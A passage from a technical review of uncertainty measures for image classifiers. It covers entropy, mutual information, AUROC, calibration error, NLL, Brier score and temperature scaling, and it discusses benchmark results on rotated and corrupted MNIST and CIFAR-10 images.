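| cat 0.91 | dog 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| cat 0.46, dog 0.46 | cat 0.46, dog 0.46 | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 |

Researchers often call the average entropy "aleatoric" uncertainty, or noise in the data that more training images would not remove. They call the mutual information "epistemic" uncertainty, or uncertainty about the weights, which more images could reduce. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call this distinction a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and the features it receives. For example, a cat and a dog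 that look identical at 32 by 32 pixels might be easy to tell apart in a sharper photograph.

The distinction is useful when choosing which images to label next. Mutual information is the better guide, because predictive entropy is also high for images too blurred to recognize, whose labels teach a network little. Gillis and Trappenberg also warn that predictive entropy can be a misleading sign that an image is unfamiliar, since an ambiguous but ordinary image can score just as high. Li and colleagues object that uncertainty about the label is the wrong quantity for detecting unfamiliar images, and their objection applies to both parts of predictive entropy.

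With $M$ sampled networks, mutual information cannot exceed $\ln M$. Two networks that are certain of different classes reach the limit of 0.69, and a deep ensemble of five cannot exceed 1.61, even though predictive entropy for ten classes can reach 2.30. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) questions whether mutual information is an appropriate measure of epistemic uncertainty, and Gillis and Trappenberg cite a result that it can be too low when there are many classes.

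The formula above averages probabilities, but some implementations average the logits and then apply softmax, which also changes the result. In the cat-and-dog disagreement, averaging logits would give 0.35 to each of the two favoured classes and 0.037 to each of the others, for an entropy of 1.71 instead of 1.08.

### From entropies to a detection score

The simplest way to present the results is to draw two histograms of predictive entropy, one for ordinary test images and one for unfamiliar images. Ideally, most ordinary images have entropies near 0 and most unfamiliar ones have entropies near the maximum.

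We can use entropy to detect unfamiliar images by flagging every image whose entropy exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose three familiar images have entropies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and three unfamiliar ones have 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5. A threshold of 0.4 flags all the unfamiliar images but also one familiar image. A threshold of 1.0 flags no familiar images but misses one unfamiliar image. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of unfamiliar images flagged against the share of familiar images flagged at every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under this curve.

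The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen familiar one, so it can be calculated by counting pairs. The unfamiliar image has the higher entropy in eight of the nine possible pairs. In the other pair, its entropy is 0.5 and the familiar image's is 0.9. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 89%, compared with about 50% for random scores.

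AUROC depends only on the order of the entropies. Dividing all six by ten would leave it at 8/9, but the network would be almost certain about every image, including the unfamiliar ones. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that the probabilities are sensible.

Papers often also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives, which measures errors at one strict threshold. Its meaning depends on which images count as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar images as positives, so the rate is the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold set to let through 95% of familiar ones. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats unfamiliar images as positives, so the rate is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

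The two versions can give different rates. Suppose the second unfamiliar image above had an entropy of 0.8 instead of 1.2. With so few images, we have to use 100% instead of 95%. A threshold that passes all the familiar images also passes two of the three unfamiliar ones, a false positive rate of 67%. A threshold that flags all the unfamiliar images also flags one of the three familiar ones, a rate of 33%. The AUROC is 7/9 either way, because swapping which class counts as positive and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pair in the same order, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

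The false positive rate can be high even when the AUROC is good. Lafage and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet. On datasets very different from ImageNet, its average AUROC was 90.75%, but its average false positive rate was 37.92%.

The proportion of unfamiliar images in the test doesn't affect the AUROC, but it does affect what share of the flagged images are unfamiliar. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. If 1 image in 100 is unfamiliar, then among 10,000 images the detector correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495.

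An AUROC's meaning depends on which groups it separates and which score it uses. In the main results table of Osawa and colleagues, it measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions, using only ordinary images. Their AUROCs for SVHN appear beside entropy histograms but are calculated from the confidence in the most likely class.

### Scores that need the correct label

If the test images have labels from the trained classes, researchers can check whether the probabilities are right. To calculate expected calibration error, they sort $N$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_S$ by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

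$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

Suppose a network makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 48 right, and makes 40 predictions with 65% confidence and gets 22 right. Its accuracies are 80% and 55%, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 10 percentage points. Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of $0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0.10=0.13$.

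This number alone doesn't reveal whether the network is too confident or not confident enough. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, therefore propose a signed version that drops the absolute value:

$$\text{sECE}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big(\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\big)$$

A negative signed ECE means the network is mostly overconfident, and a positive one means it is mostly underconfident. The example has a signed ECE of −0.13.

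Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the signed ECE. If 35 of the 40 less confident predictions had been correct, instead of 22, that bin would be underconfident by 22.5 points. The two bins would contribute −0.09 and +0.09, so the signed ECE would be 0 while the ordinary ECE would be 0.18. Seligmann and colleagues report both for this reason, though they found that the two usually have nearly the same size, because most networks err in the same direction on nearly all predictions.

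The choice of bins can affect the ECE as much as the network does. If all 100 predictions in the last example were in a single bin, both the accuracy and the average confidence would be 83%, and the ECE would fall from 0.18 to 0. The signed ECE doesn't depend on the bins, because it always equals overall accuracy minus average confidence. Ovadia and colleagues point out that bins with unequal numbers of predictions also have unequal estimation errors. Setting the edges so that every bin has the same number of predictions makes these errors roughly equal.

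Two other common scores avoid bins by comparing each list of probabilities directly with the correct label $y$. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a prediction is $-\ln p_y$. The Brier score is the squared distance between the list and the ideal answer, which has 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y]\big)^2$$

Lower is better for both, and researchers report the average over the test set. Some papers leave out the division by $K$ in the Brier score, which makes it ten times larger for CIFAR-10, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

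NLL penalizes a very small probability on the correct class much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose a ten-class network gives 0.91 to a wrong class and 0.01 to each of the others, including the correct one. Its NLL is 4.61 and its Brier score is 0.181. If the correct class had received 0.0001 instead, with the difference spread evenly over the other eight classes, the NLL would double to 9.21, but the Brier score would rise only to about 0.183. Ovadia and colleagues list overemphasis on very small probabilities as the drawback of NLL. The drawback of the Brier score is its insensitivity to the probabilities of rare events.

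Osawa and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early deep image network, on CIFAR-10 using the Adam optimiser without data augmentation, and the resulting model was badly overconfident. It classified every training image correctly but only 67.94% of the test images. Its ECE was 0.262, and its confidence exceeded its accuracy, so its average confidence must have been around 94%. Its NLL was 2.83, worse than the 2.30 it would have scored by giving every class 10% on every image, even though it was right about two-thirds of the time. If the correct predictions added almost nothing to the NLL, the wrong ones averaged about 8.8 nats each, equivalent to giving the true class a probability of about 1 in 7,000.

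VOGN, the variational method in the same paper, reached 69.03% accuracy on the same task with an ECE of 0.024 and an NLL of 0.93. The accuracies were nearly equal, so the difference in NLL comes mainly from the probabilities. (The table gives the same ECE for the network trained with Adam and augmentation. One of the two is probably a copying error, and the number fits the unaugmented network better. The augmented one had 73.59% accuracy, so it would have needed an average confidence of almost 100%.)

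### Proper scoring rules and missing labels

NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose that 70% of the images of a certain blurry kind show ships and 30% show airplanes. Always answering "70% ship" gives an average NLL of 0.61, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.93 from the overconfident answer "95% ship" or the 0.69 from the underconfident answer "50% ship".

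ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Ovadia and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the image and always returns the overall frequency of each class. On CIFAR-10, which has the same number of test images in each class, this model gives every class a probability of 10% for every image. Its confidence and accuracy are both 10%, so its ECE is 0, the best possible score.

The Brier score penalises this model because it also measures how informative the predictions are. It equals the uncertainty in the labels minus resolution, which rewards predictions that differ from the overall class frequencies, plus reliability, which penalises poor calibration. The constant model's reliability and resolution are both 0, so its Brier score is 0.09, the uncertainty of ten equally common labels. A network that extracts useful information from the images can score lower.

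None of these scores works when a CIFAR-10 network is given SVHN images. NLL and the Brier score both depend on which class is correct, and the network has no class for house numbers. For ECE, a tester could count every prediction as wrong, but then the accuracy in every bin would be 0 and the ECE would equal the average confidence. Even a network that gave all 10 classes equal probability would have an ECE of 0.10.

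### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before softmax:

$$p_T(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}e^{f_r(x)/T}}$$

Unlike the posterior temperature, this $T$ leaves the weights alone and changes only the final probabilities.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that calibration was getting worse even as networks made fewer classification errors. To correct overconfidence, it proposes temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number, $T$, and it reports that this was often the most effective fix. The user chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on labelled images the network did not train on. Dividing by $T$ doesn't change the order of the logits, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

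Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove several properties that make its effect on entropy clear. With $\beta=1/T$, the entropy of a prediction changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta}=-\beta\,\text{Var}(f),$$

where $\text{Var}(f)$ is the variance of the logits, weighted by the scaled probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, so raising $T$ raises the entropy of every prediction, except when all the logits are already equal.

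For example, at $T=2$ the earlier prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others becomes 0.51 and 0.054, and its entropy rises from 0.50 to 1.76 nats. The calculation uses only the logits, so the change is the same for any two images with the same logits, even if one shows a ship and the other a house number.

Mattei and Loureiro also show that temperature scaling changes a prediction as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, for a given change in entropy. At the best temperature, the average entropy on the held-out images equals the average NLL on them. The network's uncertainty then matches its performance on familiar images, but the procedure uses no unfamiliar images, so it cannot enable the network to recognize them.

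The fit can fail if the held-out set is too small. If the network classifies all of it correctly, the best temperature is zero, which makes every prediction completely certain. Requiring $T\geq1$ prevents scaling from making the network more confident than it was.

Scaling can still change the AUROC, because it doesn't raise all entropies by the same amount. A prediction of 60% and 40% for two classes has an entropy of 0.67, higher than the 0.54 of a prediction that gives 90% to one class and spreads the rest evenly over nine others. At $T=2$, the entropies become 0.69 and 1.79, which reverses their order. In principle this could help or hurt detection. For the vision transformer of Lafage and colleagues, scaling slightly reduced the AUROC on very different datasets, from 90.75% to 90.44%, while accuracy stayed at 80.67%. For a deep ensemble of three such networks, it reduced the ECE from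 0.03 to 0.01 but also reduced the AUROC from 92.05% to 91.18%.

High average entropy on unfamiliar images does not guarantee good calibration on altered ones. When Ovadia and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of the methods they compared, but its calibration deteriorated on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

### High entropy from underfitting

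Poor training can raise entropy, as a high temperature does. A network that has learned little from its data makes uncertain predictions on almost all images, including unfamiliar ones. If a paper reports only the entropy on unfamiliar images, this network can appear better at detecting them than a well-trained one.

Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, produced this effect deliberately. They used mean-field variational inference and multiplied the KL term, which pulls the distribution of the weights towards the prior, by a factor proportional to $\tau$, so a larger $\tau$ strengthens this pull. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\tau$, averaged the predictions of 50 sampled sets of weights for each value, and plotted the predictive entropies on 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on images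 from SVHN.

With a very small $\tau$, the network was confident on CIFAR-10, and its entropies on SVHN were widely spread. As $\tau$ increased, the entropies rose on both datasets, especially on SVHN. When $\tau$ was too large, the weights stayed close to the prior, and the entropies on both datasets clustered tightly at high values. Someone who looked only at the SVHN histograms would prefer this last network, even though it had learned too little to confidently recognise the objects it was trained on.

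The calibration error did not show the problem either. At large $\tau$, accuracy fell and NLL rose, but ECE was low because confidence was as low as accuracy. At intermediate values, confidence fell faster than accuracy, so the network became underconfident and its ECE increased. A network with an intermediate $\tau$ could therefore have a worse ECE than one that had learned almost nothing.

Huix and colleagues also proved that the standard objective can cause this collapse even without a large $\tau$. For two-layer networks that average the outputs of their neurons, with the KL term at its normal weight, the best mean-field approximation approaches the prior as the number of neurons grows, so the logits shrink towards zero and all classes become equally probable. This result doesn't cover deep networks with other scalings, but it shows that a Bayesian network's high entropy on unfamiliar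 images may come from the approximation and the prior rather than from the images being unfamiliar.

The extreme case is a model that always gives every class a probability of 10%. The table compares its scores with the best possible scores when the familiar images come from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from SVHN.

| Score | 10% for every class | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100% |
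| ECE on CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed ECE on CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 |
| NLL on CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Brier score on CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Average entropy on SVHN | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 50% | 100% |

The model scores perfectly on both versions of ECE and on SVHN entropy, but its accuracy, NLL, Brier score and AUROC show that it is useless.

When Osawa and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with Monte Carlo dropout, its entropies were generally high, even on CIFAR-10, which they attributed to too much noise. The dropout network had lower test accuracy than the network trained with Adam (82.85% compared with 86.00%) and a higher ECE (0.166 compared with 0.082). But its NLL was slightly better (0.51 compared with 0.55), so it would have ranked above the Adam network on NLL alone. The Adam network was overconfident and the dropout network was usually underconfident,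 a difference that a signed ECE would have shown.

Anyone who reports entropy on unfamiliar images should also report the same network's accuracy and entropies on ordinary test images, preferably with both sets of entropies in one plot, to show whether the network is simply uncertain about everything. An AUROC alone is not enough, because an underfitted network with an entropy of 2.28 on every CIFAR-10 image and 2.29 on every SVHN image would have an AUROC of 100% while being almost completely uncertain about every CIFAR-10 image. NLL or the Brier score on labelled images would reveal this, and the signed ECE would show whether the network's probabilities were generally too low.

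The comparison should also test whether a single temperature could have produced the same increase in entropy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends a similar control for calibration, which is to temperature-scale each model before comparing them, because differences in overall confidence could hide other trends. For entropy, a tester could fit a separate temperature for each network on the same held-out CIFAR-10 images, then compare their entropies on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If the Bayesian network's advantage disappears, it was probably only a difference in overall confidence. If the advantage remains and accuracy is similar, the sampled networks are contributing something that a single temperature cannot.

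## Tests with altered brightness, rotation and position

To test a network on altered images, a researcher trains it once on ordinary pictures and fixes its weights. The researcher then runs the same test set through it repeatedly, altering the pictures a little more each time, and records accuracy, entropy and calibration at every step. Because the underlying pictures and their labels stay the same, any change in the scores comes from the alteration.

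### How researchers alter the images

When a program rotates an image, the turned pixels no longer line up with the grid, so the program has to estimate each new pixel from several old ones. In their 2019 benchmark, Ovadia and colleagues did this with spline interpolation, which fits smooth curves through the neighbouring values. Even a small rotation therefore slightly alters the strokes of a digit as well as tilting them.

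Ovadia and colleagues used cyclic translations, which move every pixel sideways by the same number of columns and bring pixels that leave at one edge back in at the other. MNIST digits have blank margins, so a move of two or three columns changes only the digit's position. A move of 14 columns, half the width of the picture, usually cuts the digit in two and leaves the pieces at opposite edges.

An image can be brightened by adding a constant to every pixel or by multiplying every pixel by a constant. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), both methods have to cap the result at 1. On MNIST, which has white strokes on a black background, adding 0.5 leaves the strokes at 1 and turns the background grey, which halves the contrast. Adding 1 erases the digit. Doubling the values leaves the background black and only brightens the grey edges of the strokes. Hein and colleagues' theorem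 about growing confidence also involves multiplying the pixel values, but the cap limits how far a real image can be scaled.

To test on altered CIFAR-10 images, most researchers use a ready-made collection, CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed its corruptions in 2019. They include types of noise, blur, weather effects and brightness changes, each at five strengths, but no rotations or translations. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types, which makes 80 altered copies of the test set. Other studies use 15 or 19, so their averages don't cover the same images.

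### What the curves should look like

In the ideal that Ovadia and colleagues describe, entropy rises as accuracy falls, and calibration error stays level.

It is possible to say how much the entropy has to rise. If a prediction has confidence $c$, its entropy is at least $2\ln 2\,(1-c)$ nats. The two are equal when the network is certain, and when it gives two classes 50% each. Averaging over the test set, and using the fact that a calibrated network's average confidence equals its accuracy, gives

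$$\text{average entropy}\;\geq\;2\ln 2\,(1-\text{accuracy})\;\approx\;1.39\times\text{error rate}.$$

A network that gets 40% of the altered pictures wrong must be overconfident if its average entropy is below 0.55 nats. Higher entropy doesn't show that it is well calibrated, because a network that gives 10% to every class on every picture also far exceeds this bound.

### Alterations that are milder or harsher than they seem

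Whether an alteration is unfamiliar to a network depends on how the network was trained. Ovadia and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images that they padded by four pixels on every side, cropped at random to the original size, and sometimes mirrored. Because this training included shifts of up to four pixels in any direction, the network's entropy ought to stay low when test images are shifted by three pixels. The doctoral thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) likewise describes training with random shifts of up to a tenth of the image's size, which would be almost three pixels on an MNIST digit. Two papers could therefore report different results for the same translation because only one of them trained with shifts.

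Rotation has a different problem because it can make a label wrong. A 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, but the test still counts "6" as the correct answer, so it records a confident mistake when a network reasonably answers "9" with 95% confidence. The digits 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down, so accuracy can recover between 90 and 180 degrees even though the rotation is larger. Turning a 6 upside down isn't covariate shift, because the label no longer fits the image, and it's hard to say what entropy the network should have.

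Strong brightening can remove the evidence for an image's label, even though the label stays valid. Pixel values are capped at 1, so adding 0.3 to pixels of 0.75 and 0.95 turns both into 1, and a white ship against a pale sky may lose its outline. No network can recover a difference that the cap has removed, so high entropy is the right response. With mild brightening, if few pixels reach the cap, the differences between neighbouring pixels remain, and a network that relies on them need not become less certain.

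### The 2019 benchmark on MNIST

For the MNIST tests, Ovadia and colleagues trained LeNet, a small network with two convolutional layers, for 20 epochs. They compared a standard network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks and mean-field variational inference. They also tested two variants that need less computation because they apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. They averaged 300 predictions for the methods that draw random samples, and repeated everything ten times.

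Accuracy fell for every method as the digits were rotated or shifted further, with little difference between methods. The Brier scores differed more clearly. Variational inference had the worst accuracy on unaltered digits, but under strong alteration it had the best Brier score by a wide margin. Its predictions also had higher entropy and lower confidence.

These results are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose network A always has 99% confidence and network B always has 60%, and each spreads the remainder evenly over the other nine classes. With the Brier score divided by ten, where lower is better, a wrong answer scores 0.198 for A and 0.129 for B. A correct answer scores almost zero for A and 0.018 for B. If both get 1% of the digits wrong, A's average is 0.002 and B's is 0.019. If both get half wrong, A's is 0.099 and B's is 0.073. B has the better average once the error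 rate passes about one in five, even though both networks classify the same number of digits correctly.

Variational inference may have done best partly for this reason. Ovadia and colleagues also found that its predictions above a given confidence were more often correct than those of other methods, which matters if a user acts only on confident answers. However, a network that is less confident overall has fewer predictions above any fixed threshold, so the threshold is in effect stricter for that network. A test of whether variational inference is better at identifying its own mistakes would have to keep the same number of pictures for each method.

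Nearly every method except the plain standard network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling on strongly altered digits. This is probably because LeNet makes very few mistakes on the unaltered digits used to fit the temperature, so they contain little information about how overconfident it will be on digits rotated by 60 degrees.

### The 2019 benchmark on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues tested a 20-layer residual network on the 80 corrupted test sets. They reported the quartiles of each score across these sets, so a quarter of the sets exceeded the upper quartile below.

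| Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.431 |
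| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 |

(The formula in the paper divides the Brier score by the number of classes, but these scores can't include that division, because the worst possible value would then be 0.2.)

Ensembles did best overall, in both accuracy on corrupted pictures and these scores. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile, but its ECE rose eightfold between the lower and upper quartiles, while the ensemble's rose less than fourfold. A single temperature corrects for the amount of overconfidence found on clean pictures, and corruption increases that amount. The paper's summary ranks dropout above temperature scaling, but the table gives weaker support for that ranking. Dropout had the better Brier score, but its ECE at the upper quartile was almost the same, 0.174 against 0.180.

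Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensemble of ten did better only because it has ten times as many weights as a single network. They doubled the number of filters in the standard and dropout networks, but the larger networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. Increasing the ensemble to 50 networks helped, but five already gave most of the benefit.

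Variational inference, the best method on MNIST under strong alteration, ranked in the middle here. Ovadia and colleagues warn that how methods rank on MNIST doesn't reflect how they rank on other datasets.

The reversal is difficult to explain because the two tests differed in many ways. On MNIST, every layer of LeNet was variational and the images were rotated or translated. On CIFAR-10, variational inference was too hard to run on the whole residual network, so Ovadia and colleagues made only one layer in each block variational. They also removed batch normalisation from this network and changed its activation function, so its scores reflect a different network as well as a different method. Neither test used exact Bayesian inference. The HMC networks of Izmailov and colleagues, which come much closer to it, did worse than standard networks on most of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets.

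### The CIFAR-10 test repeated in 2026

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with an 18-layer network, at the highest corruption strength only. They used four networks per ensemble, four dropout passes and 75 training epochs instead of 200. Their results for the single network, dropout and the ensemble still closely matched the 2019 results on clean and corrupted pictures. They also reported entropy alongside accuracy and ECE, so the bound above can be used.

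Their subject was BatchEnsemble, a method meant to give the benefits of an ensemble at almost the memory cost of one network. All members share one weight matrix $W$ per layer, and member $i$ multiplies it, entry by entry, by a matrix built from two short vectors of its own:

$$W_i = W\circ r_i s_i^{\top}.$$

Four members need 11.22 million weights in total, compared with 11.17 million for one network and 44.71 million for an ordinary ensemble of four.

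| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Clean entropy | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE | Corrupted entropy | Least entropy if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 0.07 | 55.8% | 0.323 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 0.12 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.14 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.09 | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

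The last column applies the bound to the corrupted accuracy of each method; it isn't in the paper.

Entropy rose with corruption for every method, but far too little. The single network's error rate rose from 6% to 44%, but its entropy reached only about half the minimum possible for a calibrated network. If it was overconfident at nearly all confidence levels, its average confidence was still around 88%. Its negative log-likelihood was 2.55, worse than the 2.30 of a uniform guess. The ensemble's entropy just reached the minimum, which a calibrated network could attain only if each prediction were either certain or split evenly between two classes. The ensemble was still badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.206.

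The ensemble's advantage under heavy corruption is therefore mostly in its confidence. It was less than two percentage points more accurate than the single network and as accurate as dropout, but the gap in entropy was large.

Zamyatin and colleagues also measured the disagreement between members, using the quantity that the previous section called mutual information. It was 0.18 nats for the ensemble on corrupted pictures, 0.09 for dropout and 0.01 for BatchEnsemble. Subtracting it from the ensemble's entropy leaves 0.42 for the average member, more than the single network's 0.33. So about two-thirds of the ensemble's extra entropy came from disagreement, and the rest came from members that were less certain to begin with. (A member on its own is a standard network, so some detail of training presumably differed.)

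BatchEnsemble behaved like a single network because its members were nearly identical. In a separate test on MNIST, Zamyatin and colleagues found that pairs of BatchEnsemble members hardly ever chose different labels, even on corrupted digits and pictures of clothing, while members of an ordinary ensemble disagreed substantially. They also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weights open to independently trained networks. The method's inventors had reported better results with wider and deeper networks trained for 250 to 375 epochs, and Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to that scale.

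A version of BatchEnsemble that alters the convolution filters directly had an entropy of 0.54 on corrupted pictures, close to the ensemble's 0.59. But its members barely disagreed (0.04), its accuracy was the lowest of all at 52.1%, and its ECE was 0.275. Its entropy was high because each member was less certain on every kind of picture, including clean ones.

### Rotated digits since 2019

More recent work on rotated digits mostly introduces new Bayesian methods and uses rotation as one test among several.

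Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, place the prior on the function that the network computes instead of on its weights. The user can then favor smooth functions, for example, which is hard to do with a prior on the weights. They rotated the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test images by increasing angles and plotted the average entropy. With their method, entropy was low at small angles and rose steadily. Mean-field variational inference, the Laplace approximation and an earlier function-space method already had high entropy at small angles, which Cinquin and Bamler suspect is a sign of underfitting.

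Their scores on unrotated images partly support this. On MNIST the new method reached 99.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.002, while Laplace reached 98.4% with 0.048. Mean-field inference fits the explanation less well. On Fashion-MNIST it had the highest accuracy of all the methods, 91.3%, and the lowest ECE, 0.010, so its entropy on those images was about right.

Cinquin and Bamler conclude that their method behaves like a well-calibrated Bayesian model, but they plotted entropy and not accuracy. Calibration under rotation requires entropy to rise, but the results of Zamyatin and colleagues show that it can rise and still lag far behind the errors. The new method also had the help of extra unlabelled images, which mean-field inference and Laplace don't use. During training it pulls the network towards the prior on these images, which are either random noise or handwritten Japanese characters.

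In *Walking on the Fiber*, Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025) collect many settings of the weights around one trained network. They repeatedly push the weights a short way in a random direction and correct them with a few training steps. A second network then learns to generate similar settings. They compared negative log-likelihoods on MNIST digits rotated from 0 to 90 degrees, a range too small to turn a 6 into a 9. Their method was competitive up to 30 degrees but got worse beyond that, where they note that the digits can't always be told apart.

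Some of the competing methods in that comparison performed poorly even on upright digits, so their rotation curves are weak evidence about the effect of rotation. One version of the Laplace approximation got only 19% of upright digits right, with a negative log-likelihood of 2.42. Reichlin and colleagues attribute such results to Laplace's sensitivity to network size and to the quality of the solution it starts from. The same Laplace network had an ECE of 0.048, less than half the 0.105 of a deep ensemble that got 98% right. With so few errors, overconfidence can't explain an ECE that high, so the ensemble must have been underconfident.

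Manchingal tested a non-Bayesian network that assigns degrees of belief to sets of classes, such as "3 or 8", and then converts them into ordinary class probabilities. When one digit 3 was rotated from −90 to 90 degrees, the network's entropy was low within 30 degrees of upright and high at larger angles. A single digit is only an illustration, but Reichlin and colleagues found the same 30-degree limit with a very different method. The limit may have more to do with the digits than with either network. People write at a slant, so a slightly rotated 3 resembles some of the 3s in the training set.

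### CIFAR-10-C at each strength

*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy and ECE at every corruption strength, averaged over 19 types of corruption and five training runs. These results show how performance changes as the corruption gets stronger, which scores at strength 5 alone or pooled over all strengths do not. The paper tests small transformers, in which attention is the step that combines information from different patches of the image. It replaces attention's fixed output with a probability distribution derived from a Gaussian process. The resulting network is closely related to a Bayesian one, but its uncertainty is in what a layer computes and not in the weights.

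The table compares three versions: a standard transformer, their own method, and an older and slower Gaussian process method called SGPA.

| Strength | Standard accuracy | Standard ECE | SGPA accuracy | SGPA ECE | New method accuracy | New method ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.5% | 0.065 | 66.5% | 0.025 | 75.9% | 0.046 |
| 1 | 68.1% | 0.079 | 61.3% | 0.055 | 70.2% | 0.047 |
| 2 | 63.7% | 0.106 | 55.6% | 0.090 | 65.3% | 0.074 |
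| 3 | 60.5% | 0.131 | 53.0% | 0.104 | 62.0% | 0.094 |
| 4 | 56.4% | 0.164 | 49.5% | 0.130 | 57.6% | 0.123 |
| 5 | 50.3% | 0.209 | 44.1% | 0.161 | 51.4% | 0.160 |

The new method was the most accurate at every strength and the best calibrated from strength 1 on. Its accuracy lead over the standard transformer shrank from 4.4 percentage points on clean pictures to 1.1 at strength 5, while its lead in ECE grew from 0.019 to 0.049. Its ECE still more than tripled between clean pictures and strength 5, so it also lacks the level calibration curve that Ovadia and colleagues hoped for. SGPA had the best ECE on clean pictures and almost matched the new method's ECE at strength 5, but its accuracy at that strength was about seven points lower.

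A second version of the new method was two points more accurate than the standard transformer on clean pictures, but less accurate at all five strengths of alteration. A spectral-normalised Gaussian process, also included for comparison, had nearly the same ECE as the standard transformer throughout, with 0.207 against 0.209 at the strongest alteration.

Mahfoozi and colleagues tested dropout and temperature scaling on clean pictures but report no results for either on corrupted ones. On clean CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced the standard transformer's ECE only from 0.065 to 0.062. It would still have been a useful control on corrupted pictures, because it helped considerably on mildly corrupted ones in the 2019 benchmark.

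Mahfoozi and colleagues also added noise to just 12 of the 256 patches in a photograph of a bird, once on the bird and once on the background. Both times the network still classified the image as a bird, and its uncertainty rose mainly around the noisy patches. This does not necessarily mean that uncertainty about the label also rose, and there is little reason for noise on the background to raise it.

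### One alteration at a time

In the 2019 table, Brier scores vary more with the type and strength of the corruption than with the choice of method. The ensemble's score was 0.165 at the lower quartile and 0.572 at the upper one, while the medians of all seven methods lie between 0.299 and 0.431. Averaging over corruptions hides most of the variation between corrupted sets.

Ovadia and colleagues examined Gaussian blur separately. As the blur increased, averaging more samples improved the Brier scores of dropout and variational inference, but going beyond about five samples helped little. More samples made almost no difference to the last-layer methods, which is consistent with their poor results in the table. Reichlin and colleagues plotted 15 corruption types separately, and their method was competitive on only some of them. They compared negative log-likelihoods, which depend on both accuracy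 and confidence, so a method could do well by classifying more images correctly or just by being less confident. Their posterior for CIFAR-10 covered only the last two layers of the network.

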